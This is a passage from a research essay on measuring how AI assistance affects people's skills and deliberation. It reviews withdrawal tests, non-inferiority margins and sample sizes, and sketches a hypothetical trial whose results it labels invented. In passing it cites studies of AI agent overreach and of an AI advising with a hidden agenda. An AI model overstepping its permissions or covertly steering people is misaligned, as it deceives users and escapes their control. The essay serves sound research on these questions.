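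Comparing people's unaided scores before and after they use an AI can mislead too, because people improve with practice. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people solve puzzles in which they put six objects in order. In the middle phase, some could pay a small number of points for an AI to reveal where an object belonged. People with the cheapest help placed 1.32 more objects correctly per minute at the end than at the start, which looks like good progress. But people with no AI improved by 1.95. (The evidence for this difference is weak, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.10.)

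The two groups had similar final accuracy, but people who had previously had cheap help from the AI took 112 seconds per puzzle, while people who had never had the AI took 92. A withdrawal test should therefore record time as well as accuracy.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), reports three withdrawal tests with 1,222 online participants. People solved fraction or reading problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the AI already had the solutions, so people could get them by typing "answer?" After about ten minutes, the AI disappeared without warning, although the instructions had said it wouldn't be available for every problem. Everyone then did the same three problems alone.

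| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved after no AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped after no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

These are the effect sizes in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Experiment | Effect of AI on solving | Effect of AI on skipping |
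|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | −0.42 (−0.66 to −0.19) | +0.25 (0.02 to 0.48) |
| 2: fractions | −0.19 (−0.36 to −0.03) | +0.10 (−0.07 to 0.26) |
| 3: reading | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) | +0.42 (0.11 to 0.72) |

Experiment 1 probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 25% of the no-AI arm but only 3% of the AI arm, so the no-AI arm lost many of its weakest members before the comparison.

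Experiment 2 fixed this by screening people on easy problems before anyone had the AI, and the exclusion rates were then nearly equal (12% and 13%). The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6. The experiment changed in other ways too, so the screening may not explain the whole reduction, but the second estimate is more trustworthy.

In the fraction experiments, skipped problems counted as unsolved, and the increase in skipping was about half as large as the fall in problems solved. So some of the apparent decline in arithmetic may have occurred because people gave up on problems they could have solved.

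After Experiment 2, people in the AI arm reported how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | Share of the AI arm | Solved alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |

For comparison, the no-AI arm solved 77%. People chose how to use the AI, so these results can't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is safe. Those who ignored the AI did 12 points better than people who never had it. Ignoring it is unlikely to have improved their arithmetic, so the groups probably differed in ability or motivation, even though their scores on the easy problems beforehand were not significantly different. To test whether hints are safer, experimenters would have to randomly assign people to an AI that gives only hints.

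### High-school mathematics

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a similar test with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. The experimenters assigned whole classes to practise with textbooks and notes only, with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or with a tutoring version of it. The tutoring version had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

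The table adds the estimated effect of each chatbot to the no-AI average.

| Practice condition | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutoring version | 65 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The drop in exam scores was 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations, close to the result of Liu and colleagues' second experiment.

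The tutoring version more than doubled practice scores but had almost no effect on the exam (the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2). A school that looked only at practice scores would have thought both chatbots were a success. Students misjudged the effects too. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutoring version thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

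Bastani and colleagues conclude that students did worse on the exam mainly because they had used the plain chatbot as a crutch. Another possible explanation is that students learned the chatbot's mistakes, since it correctly answered their most common message, "What is the answer?", only 51% of the time. But the exam loss was not significantly larger on problems where the chatbot tended to get the matching practice problem wrong. The tutoring version both avoided errors and withheld answers, so the trial can't show for certain which change protected students.

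### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Unlike students, who are still acquiring a skill, professionals may lose one they already have. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI to spot growths in the colon performed without it. The data came from four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*. The centres introduced the AI in late 2021.

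Before doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site.

This is a large drop in something that matters to patients, but all four centres adopted the AI, so there is no comparison group of doctors who never had it. Other things may have changed over those months. For example, patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, so a somewhat younger group of patients would lower the detection rate even if the doctors' skill hadn't changed. The study adjusted for age and sex and still found 31% lower odds of detection after the centres adopted the AI, but it couldn't adjust for differences that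 nobody recorded.

If the rate at similar hospitals without AI had fallen from 28% to 25% over the same period, the AI would account for only about half of the drop in Poland. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends a randomised rollout, in which teams get a system in random order. Hospitals still waiting for the AI would show how much detection rates change without it.

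Even a randomised rollout would not explain why doctors found fewer adenomas. They could have become worse at recognising adenomas or searched less carefully. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk suspects over-reliance on the AI is partly responsible. Not all colonoscopy studies agree, however. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes research by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring about deskilling.

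### Four explanations for a drop

When people do worse after losing an AI, they may have less skill than if they had never used it, or they may be making less effort. They may also be thrown off by the sudden change, or have got used to handing work to the AI. These explanations call for different remedies, and an ordinary withdrawal test can't show which one applies.

| Explanation | What to add to the trial | Result that would support it |
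|---|---|---|
| Less skill | A delayed test on new problems, with payment for right answers | The gap between the arms remains |
| Less effort | Payment for right answers for a random half of each arm | The gap is smaller among people who are paid |
| Disruption | A short practice block between removal and the test | The gap is smaller after the block |
| A habit of delegating | A final phase in which everyone may use the AI | Former AI users ask for more help with problems they can do alone |

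Trattner suggests waiting 7 to 14 days before testing people's skill without the AI, and longer if the question is about professional or educational use. The test problems have to be new, because otherwise people may remember the answers. In an experiment by Barcaui (2025), summarised in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had used traditional methods. A gap that lasts this long is unlikely to be due to the shock of losing the AI. The chatbot users may have learned less in the first place or forgotten more, and an unaided test straight after studying would help to separate the two.

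**Effort.** Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on getting answers right, so they had little reason to persist with a tedious problem. In the Turkish school, the exam counted towards students' grades and the plain chatbot still lowered scores, so a lack of incentives can't fully explain that result. Experimenters who pay for correct answers need to supervise the test, because the payments also give people a reason to use AI secretly.

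Taking the AI away can itself disrupt people's performance. In their second and third experiments, Liu and colleagues also gave the no-AI arm a sidebar, with worked examples or reading tips, and removed it before the test. This controls for the change in the screen's appearance, but losing three familiar examples is much less disruptive than losing GPT-5. A practice block gives people time to adjust, but it should not include feedback, which could teach them the skill the test measures.

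Someone who can solve a problem alone may still prefer, out of habit, to ask the AI. An unaided test may not reveal this, so experimenters should then give both arms access to the AI and record who uses it, when and for what. Charging for help shows how strong the preference is. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people asked for help an average of 6.7 times when it cost 0.1 points and 3.3 times when it cost 0.18, though this difference was only weakly supported. Before getting access, the no-AI arm should see a demonstration of the AI. Otherwise, former AI users might ask for more help only because they know how good it is.

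Experimenters can combine these additions. Imagine a trial that randomly divides both arms among four versions of the unaided test:

| Version of the test | How far the AI arm falls behind |
|---|---|
| Immediate, unpaid | 12 points |
| After a practice block, unpaid | 9 points |
| After a practice block, paid | 5 points |
| Two weeks later, after a practice block, paid | 4 points |

Here, the practice block removes 3 points of the gap and payment removes another 4. The remaining 5 points are probably a difference in skill, and most of that difference is still there two weeks later. The split could be different if payment also helps people recover from the disruption. A fifth group, tested immediately with payment, would show whether it does. Each version needs its own participants because taking one test is practice for the next.

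### When people do better afterwards

Contractor and Reyes found that students learned more with AI. Students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On an unaided test straight afterwards, those with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those without (0.28 standard deviations). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), and their new essays, written without AI, earned higher marks from graders.

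Contractor and Reyes also compared students by how they used the AI. Those who had it explain things kept their advantage, while those who had it write for them produced better essays in the first session but not in the second. As in the fraction experiment, students chose how to use the AI. Only 9% of AI users, fewer than ten of the trial's 211 students, mainly had it do the work.

Lira and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found that people's writing improved after practice with AI, even when the AI did most of the work. They gave 2,238 people a short lesson on clear writing, then asked some of them to practise by improving a cover letter. People with an AI tool that rewrote the letter typed about a quarter as much as people who practised alone. When tested without the tool, they still wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations the same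 day and 0.41 the next day.

These scores may be too high for the AI group, because GPT-4o graded the letters on the same principles that the tool used to rewrite them. Human readers also preferred the AI group's letters, but by a smaller margin, picking them in 54% of comparisons, compared with 50% for letters by people who had practised alone.

In a later experiment, people who only read an AI-written letter improved as much as people who practised with the tool. This may help explain why the results differ from those in arithmetic. A finished cover letter is an example of the skill that people can imitate later, but the answer to a fraction problem shows almost nothing about how to solve the next one.

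Prior experience may matter too, but the direction of its effect varies between studies. Cruces and colleagues found that adults with less education kept some of the benefit of AI on unaided questions, with no sign of harm in either education group. But the questions were about the business problem people had just worked on, so they didn't test whether anyone could solve a new one. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Shen and Tamkin's programmers, who were learning an unfamiliar library, scored 17% lower on a quiz if they had used AI.

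### Longer use and harder questions

Nearly all of these experiments involved minutes or hours of AI use, and few tested people more than a week later. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects they found would last even a few hours, or whether daily use would strengthen or weaken them.

Evidence on longer use comes mainly from observational studies. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers millions of interactions on a learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. Students spent less time on the problems that AI could most easily do for them. Their later scores on this material fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones, presumably because some students used AI on the unsupervised tests. If participants in a remote withdrawal test also used AI, lost skill could look like improvement.

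Trattner describes a study in which Strömberg and colleagues (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. They estimated that adopting AI raised homework scores and lowered closed-book exam scores. Students adopted AI at different times and not at random, so the estimates depend on how similar adopters and non-adopters would have been without AI.

A larger gap in the evidence is that most of these tests have right answers, so they may not show how people deliberate over decisions that have none. Someone may do arithmetic as well as before but have stopped looking for options that a chatbot hasn't mentioned. Giving up sooner on fractions also doesn't necessarily mean thinking less carefully about whether to move a parent into a care home.

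In a withdrawal test of deliberation, experimenters could randomly assign people to spend a month either discussing a series of dilemmas with an AI or thinking them through alone. Everyone would then face a new dilemma unaided. Experimenters could count the options each person considers, estimate how much weight the person gives each reason, and see whether they change their mind after a sound objection to their reasons.

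The results would be harder to interpret than a maths score. If former AI users list three options and everyone else lists five, the former users may have become less thorough or may have learned to discard bad options quickly. Judges who don't know which group people were in could rate whether the missing options deserved consideration. The judges could also rate the best case each person can make for an option they rejected, since someone who has learned to discard bad options should be able to explain what was wrong with them.

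## Deciding what counts as preserved

When an AI group and a no-AI group get similar scores, researchers often report "no significant difference" and conclude that the AI did no harm. A small trial can produce that result even if the harm is large.

In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change*, Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 adults to do four weeks of puzzles and reading tasks with or without ChatGPT. Everyone took four parts of a standard intelligence test before and after. The change in scores did not differ significantly between the two groups on any part, and Benítez and colleagues concluded that AI improves "how we perform, not how we think".

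With 15 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for each comparison extends about 0.75 standard deviations either side of the estimate. A trial this small would usually miss an effect three times as large as the one in the Turkish school trial, where the plain chatbot lowered exam scores by about 0.2 standard deviations. Benítez and colleagues acknowledge that their sample limits what they could detect. They had also predicted that the AI group would not gain more, so the small sample made their prediction harder to refute.

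A non-significant result can still be informative if the confidence interval is narrow enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early analysis of a Swedish breast-screening trial. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a ratio of 1.2 (p = 0.052). The 95% confidence interval is 1.0 to 1.5, so the data are hard to reconcile with a meaningful fall in detection.

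### Testing against a margin

To claim that an AI preserves something, researchers have to say how large a loss would matter. The non-inferiority margin, Δ, is the largest loss they would still consider not meaningful, and they fix it in advance. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a treatment passes a non-inferiority test if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies above −Δ. An equivalence test also requires the interval to lie below +Δ. If the true loss is as large as the margin, the treatment has at most a 2.5% chance of passing.

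A non-inferiority test suits abilities such as rejecting bad advice, because nobody would object if people got better at them. An equivalence test suits the weights people give to their reasons, because an AI that makes people care much more or much less about salary has changed their deliberation.

These are possible results with a margin of 0.25 standard deviations:

| 95% confidence interval (AI minus no AI) | Verdict |
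|---|---|
| −0.10 to +0.15 | Preserved |
| −0.20 to −0.04 | Preserved, with a loss too small to matter |
| −0.45 to +0.10 | Undecided |
| −0.40 to −0.05 | Reduced, but possibly by less than the margin |
| −0.70 to −0.30 | Reduced by more than the margin |

With this margin, the second fraction experiment by Liu, Christian and colleagues would fall in the fourth row, because its interval for problems solved was −0.36 to −0.03. The increase in skipped problems was not statistically significant, but its interval reached 0.26, so the AI would narrowly fail that test too.

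The breast-screening trial did set a margin, which France's Institut national du cancer gives as 20%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared rates of interval cancer, meaning cancer diagnosed between screenings. The upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it had to stay below 1.2. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, among 105,934 women. Those figures imply a ratio of 0.88, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 1.19, so AI-supported screening passed narrowly even with that many participants. The result concerns the screening programme as a whole and doesn't show whether radiologists still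 read scans as well without AI.

A finding of equivalence proves little if the margin was chosen after the results were known. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) does not claim that its conditions were equivalent in how many required actions people completed, because the researchers had not registered a margin. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) tested whether safeguards, such as a right to appeal, matter more to job seekers when a hiring AI makes more mistakes. Four of the five safeguards met the registered margin of ±0.05, meaning that their importance hardly depended on the error rate. Two of those four would have failed with a margin of ±0.03, because their intervals reached 0.0304 and 0.0323.

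### How many people a trial needs

For a non-inferiority test comparing two means, the number of people needed in each arm is:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d²

Here d is the margin in standard deviations. The value of z₁ depends on the accepted risk of wrongly passing a system, and is 1.96 for a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. The value of z₂ depends on the desired chance of passing a system that does no harm, and is 1.28 for a 90% chance (90% power).

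The formula follows from the standard error of the difference between two means, which is √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations. The margin has to be z₁ + z₂ standard errors away from the true difference, which the formula assumes is zero. If the AI causes a small loss, d becomes the margin minus that loss.

| Margin | True loss | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | 337 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 934 |
| 0.10 | None | 2,102 |

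An equivalence test with a margin of 0.25 standard deviations needs 416 people per arm, because the whole confidence interval has to lie between the two limits. Many experiments on AI and judgment are much smaller. The assigned-lean trial had 50 participants. Splitting that many people between an AI arm and a no-AI arm would give 90% power only with a margin of about 0.92 standard deviations, which would permit a very large loss.

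Having each person make many decisions helps, but less than the number of decisions suggests, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each person makes m decisions and the correlation between them is ρ, the total number of decisions needed grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7, so 20 decisions carry about as much information as three from different people. A margin of 0.25 then requires 113 people per arm instead of 337. Treating all 20 decisions as independent would make the interval far too narrow and could let a harmful system pass. The number of cases also matters, because a thousand people judging the same six dilemmas provide good evidence about those six but much weaker evidence about dilemmas in general.

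### Where the margin comes from

*Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* reports no consensus in medicine on how to choose a non-inferiority margin, and *Quality of reporting of clinical non-inferiority and equivalence randomised trials* found that only a quarter of trial reports justified theirs. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, cites a review in which the smallest difference that mattered to patients was typically 0.25 to 0.50 standard deviations on questionnaires. A margin of 0.25 is therefore a reasonable starting point for a trial of deliberation, but only a starting point, because those questionnaires measured health. Axelsson also warns that a difference too small for one person to notice can be important as a group average.

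One option is to base the margin on how much people already differ. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) does this for software that detects seizures in newborns, using the differences between human experts' scores. But the more the experts disagree, the easier the test is to pass. Variation between individuals is also a poor guide to an acceptable shift in the average. Some doctors catch 50% of bad recommendations and others 90%, but lowering every doctor's rate by 20 points could still do harm.

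Another possible benchmark is the effect of a human adviser. If talking to a colleague slightly reduces the number of options people consider, it seems unfair to fail an AI for doing the same. But in the investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues, lay advisers promoting the worse fund were associated with a 15-point fall in good choices. Few people would accept such a loss from an AI just because a badly motivated human can cause one.

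The people affected can also say how much loss they would accept. For a diagnostic system, that includes patients as well as doctors, since missed errors harm them. Experimenters could describe concrete outcomes, such as catching 65 wrong recommendations out of 100 instead of 70, and ask whether the difference matters. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* notes that the smallest difference that matters may vary between patients and clinicians, and may be smaller than the margin the trial's designers chose. Answers will vary, and using the average would overrule the more cautious respondents, so researchers should report how many respondents would have accepted the largest loss that the data don't rule out.

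In medicine, the noninferiority margin often allows for a new treatment's other benefits. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* describes it as the loss of effectiveness that is acceptable in return for advantages such as lower cost. Setting the margin this way for deliberation would be misleading, because a developer could call judgment "preserved" when people had lost a good deal of it in exchange for speed. That exchange may be worth making, but the developer should have to argue for it openly.

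Comparing every version of a system with the no-AI baseline, rather than only with the previous version, keeps small losses from adding up. If each version is compared only with the last and the margin is 5 points, four versions in a row could each pass while judgment fell by almost 20 points in total. Axelsson describes the same danger in medicine, where critics call it "biocreep".

### Measures too weak to find a loss

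The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial unable to detect real differences makes treatments look more alike than they are, which helps them pass a non-inferiority test. Contamination and poor measures both have this effect.

A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people, as opposed to noise. Noise increases the standard deviation, so any loss looks smaller in standardised units:

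observed loss = true loss × √reliability

When a measure has a reliability of 0.5, a true loss of 0.35 standard deviations looks like 0.25. Experimenters can avoid this understatement by setting the margin in natural units, such as half an option. Noise then widens the confidence interval, which makes the test harder to pass instead of easier. Compensating for a reliability of 0.5 takes twice as many people, or 673 per arm instead of 337.

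Coding errors can still distort results reported in natural units. If coders randomly misclassify 10% of answers when judging whether people rejected bad advice, a real 10-point fall appears as an 8-point fall.

The agency prefers to add a third arm that receives a placebo, which shows whether the trial can detect the effect of a treatment already known to work. A trial of deliberation needs the reverse, an arm in which people should do worse, such as a group using an AI that states wrong answers confidently and gives no reasons. If the measures can't detect a loss in that group, a pass for the real system is very weak evidence that it preserves deliberation.

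### One score or several tests

It would be convenient to combine everything into a single agency score. Imagine a trial with these results, in standard deviations:

| Component | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Number of options considered | +0.60 |
| How far choices depend on stated reasons | 0.00 |
| Rejecting wrong advice | −0.45 |
| Average | +0.05 |

With 337 people per arm and a margin of 0.25, the average would pass almost every time, even though people have become much worse at rejecting wrong advice. A longer list of options doesn't help a patient whose doctor accepts the wrong one. Different weights would change the result, but it would still rest on the assumption that a gain in one component can make up for a loss in another.

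The alternative is to require every component to pass its own test. This needs no statistical correction for running several tests. If any component has truly fallen by as much as its margin, the system has at most a 2.5% chance of passing that component's test, and so at most a 2.5% chance of passing them all.

Requiring a system to pass every test makes harmless systems fail more often. If each of three independent tests has 90% power, a harmless system passes all three only 73% of the time (0.9³). Raising that to 90% takes 457 people per arm. A composite score can require fewer people because averaging reduces noise, and it is sensible when several questions measure the same ability.

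Claiming preservation if any one component passes would be too lenient. If all three had fallen by exactly the margin, the chance of at least one false pass would be 7.3% (1 − 0.975³). The same arithmetic applies to claims of harm, so testing three components and reporting any loss requires a correction such as Holm's method, which sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-value.

Averaging over people can hide a loss in the same way. Suppose the AI doesn't affect the 80% of a hospital's doctors who are experts, but the 20% who are novices lose half a standard deviation. The average loss is 0.10 standard deviations, so the system would pass a trial with 934 people per arm nine times out of ten. This is a realistic possibility, because experience made a large difference when radiologists saw wrong suggestions. If both novices and experts will use a system, each group needs its own test,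 with 337 people from each group in each arm. The margin for novices should arguably also be tighter, because they are still learning the skill.

### The trade-off with decision quality

An AI can improve decisions while weakening the judgment of the people who make them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

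The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust it.

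Most of those experiments predate today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and found the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results tended to be better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though that comparison can't establish cause. The estimates also don't measure long-term effects on people's skills.

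If only accuracy mattered, these results would often be a reason to remove the person. In the hotel-review task, the most accurate arrangement involved no human deliberation. Measuring accuracy therefore can't replace measuring deliberation, and improving accuracy may conflict with preserving deliberation.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) looked for the best way to divide work between people and AI. In the January 2026 version, people judged whether statements were true, sometimes with a probability supplied by GPT-4o. In some conditions, the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people saw only the rest.

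| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's assessment | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| AI decides the clear cases, people decide the rest with its assessment | 74.9% |
| AI decides the clear cases, people decide the rest without its assessment | 74.7% |

Seeing the AI's assessment improved accuracy but reduced effort by 9% to 11%, measured by time spent and use of outside sources. People also gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found themselves.

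The last two rows differ by 0.2 points, with a confidence interval of roughly half a point either side, which is good evidence that the difference is small. Once the AI had decided the clear cases, people could judge the rest without its influence, with almost no loss of accuracy. But they judged far fewer statements, and their average time per statement, counting those the AI decided, fell from about 48 seconds to 16. This arrangement protects people's independent judgment on hard cases but gives it up on easy ones, which may be where novices learn.

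Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study systems that give people a shortlist of answers and don't let them choose anything else. They define harm as a case where someone who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong because of the system. If 60 people out of 100 are right alone and 75 are right with the shortlist, the system might have helped 20 people and harmed five. In data from two studies with human participants, they found that designs with higher accuracy could also cause more of this harm.

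Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision both with and without the AI's shortlist, so counting the five requires an assumption. Straitouri and colleagues assume that shortening a list never causes someone to miss the right answer if it is still on the list. Under that assumption, the harm is the share of cases in which people are right alone and the shortlist omits the right answer. Experiments can't verify this assumption. A weaker assumption can be tested, but it gives only a range for the harm.

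### Is unaided judgment the right standard?

Unaided judgment is often poor, which is a serious objection to treating it as the thing to preserve. More than a third of the investors without an adviser chose the fund that was certain to pay less. People also have biases that don't come from AI, such as being swayed by a random number. An AI that left all of this unchanged would pass every equivalence test without helping people decide better.

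A departure from the baseline can strengthen deliberative agency. Someone who learns of another treatment has more options to weigh, and someone who gives up a conspiracy theory after seeing good evidence has responded to reasons. Counting either change as a failure of preservation would confuse preserving people's capacity to think with preserving their opinions.

But without the baseline, evaluators could not tell these improvements from losses. People also need unaided ability when a system fails, and checking an AI requires some judgment that doesn't come from the AI. People working without AI often make different mistakes, so a colleague may notice them, but if they all rely on one system, they may share its mistakes.

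The objection is right that the baseline is not an ideal. It is a reference point, like a patient's temperature before treatment, and any difference from it still has to be judged. The European Medicines Agency takes a similar view of drug trials, where meeting a non-inferiority margin does not automatically mean that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

The resulting rule is to measure how deliberation changes relative to the no-AI baseline, then judge that change by separate, stated criteria. For the options people consider, the criterion might be whether independent experts think the added ones deserved consideration and the missing ones didn't. For reasons, it might be whether people still endorse the new weights they give them after learning how the AI influenced those weights. For independent judgment, it might be people's accuracy when the AI's advice is wrong and after they stop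 using the AI. Some decisions can't be judged by their outcomes alone. For example, when a court's risk score leads a judge to detain someone, no one can observe whether that person would have reoffended if released. The criteria for such decisions have to include values such as liberty.

Researchers should register these criteria along with the margins. Otherwise, a developer whose system fails the preservation test can describe the change as an improvement.

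## A complete trial worked through with numbers

Published experiments tend to have only some parts of a full trial. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with an AI that favoured either following rules or maximising well-being, then tested them without it two weeks later. The experiment randomly assigned the AI's leaning and included an unaided test, but it had no arm without AI.

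In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a flood-barrier project, then talked to an AI that argued against the experts. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it afterwards, but the study had no comparison group that reconsidered the decision without the AI.

The trial proposed here would fill these gaps. All of its results are invented.

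### The decision and the four arms

The road into a village floods most winters, and council officers must recommend one of two schemes that cost the same. Option A raises the road so that ambulances can always get through. Option B builds ponds upstream to hold back floodwater. The ponds would also protect 40 homes, but the road would still close for about two days a year. The choice depends on how an officer weighs emergency access against protecting the homes, so both options are defensible. To check this, the researchers ask flood engineers whether either scheme is clearly better and run a pilot to see whether unaided officers split fairly evenly.

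The trial randomly assigns 1,400 officers to four arms of 350.

| Arm | What officers get after reading the case |
|---|---|
| No AI, second look | 15 minutes to think again, with the case file |
| Information sheet | 15 minutes with the case file and a page of facts about both options |
| AI leaning to A | 15 minutes with an AI that makes the honest case for A |
| AI leaning to B | 15 minutes with the same AI, making the honest case for B |

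The sheet contains the facts the AI used most often in pilot conversations, taken equally from both leans. The trial fixes the time at 15 minutes, so it can't detect harm caused by AI users deciding faster.

### The first session

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers register their measures, margins and exclusion rules, and which arms they will pool. For the number of options and the quality of later work, they pool the two AI arms and compare those 700 officers with the 350 in the no-AI arm. With a margin of 0.25 standard deviations, an AI that does no harm has about a 97% chance of passing. They never pool the arms when analysing the choice between A and B, because if one arm leaned towards A and the other towards B, the effects would cancel out.

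They also decide that the lean may shift the share choosing A by no more than 10 percentage points. This test is harder to pass. Even if the lean had no effect, 350 officers per lean would give only about an even chance of showing that the shift is within this limit. A 90% chance would take 650 per lean. The trial can therefore detect a strong lean effect but may not rule out a weak one.

Recruitment would be a serious obstacle, as it was in Rønning's experiment with leaders, and the trial would need the cooperation of many councils.

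At screening, officers report their experience and how often they use AI, then write a short recommendation on a practice case. Anyone who doesn't make a serious attempt is excluded before randomisation, so these exclusions can't differ between arms. The trial also excludes officers working on a real flood scheme, because the AI's arguments might influence their work.

The instructions ask everyone not to use any other AI, and the software records their screens. When Xu and Malkin made a similar request on Prolific, they detected no AI use, but their methods could have missed some. Rilla and colleagues describe a Prolific study that had weak protection against bots, where 45% of participants did something that suggested AI use.

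A box for listing options opens with the case and stays open until the officer decides. Officers can add or delete options, but they don't have to write anything before getting advice. The researchers count the distinct options on the final list and use timestamps to identify which ones the officer added after the advice began.

The software then randomly selects half of each arm to choose between A and B before the next stage. The rest go straight to that stage. The AI never receives an officer's first answer.

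Officers in the AI arms can ask the AI anything. The AI argues for its assigned option but doesn't invent facts, and it answers questions about the other option truthfully. Before the trial, readers who don't know the assignments look at pilot conversations and say which option the AI favours. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, ran a comparable check by giving a political questionnaire to their liberal, conservative and neutral models. The neutral model declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions, the conservative model on 6% and the liberal model on none.

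After the 15 minutes, every officer recommends A or B and explains why. To estimate reason weights, the researchers then show each officer eight short descriptions of other flood schemes and ask which they would fund. The descriptions differ at random in whether the scheme keeps the road open to ambulances, whether it protects homes and what it costs.

In the last task, each officer writes the best case for the option they rejected. Judges who don't know which arm the officer was in score the case from 0 to 10. Some officers in the AI arms will have rejected the AI's option, so they will already have heard a good case for it. The researchers therefore compare whole arms, not just the officers who followed the advice.

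### The second session and debriefing

Two weeks later, everyone works on a new problem without AI, under supervision. A leisure centre has a leaking roof, and the officers have to set out the options, recommend one and answer the strongest objection to it. Two assessors score the quality of each response. A bonus for high scores gives officers a reason to try.

The researchers then tell each officer which arm they were in. Those who used the AI learn that chance decided which option it favoured. Everyone reads the best case for each option and says whether they stand by their original recommendation. They can also withdraw their data.

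Participants have to give all their ratings of the AI before this point. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), the control group rated the accuracy of an AI's advice at about 4.9 on average, but at about 3.9 after learning about the AI's hidden agenda.

### Is it acceptable to conceal the lean?

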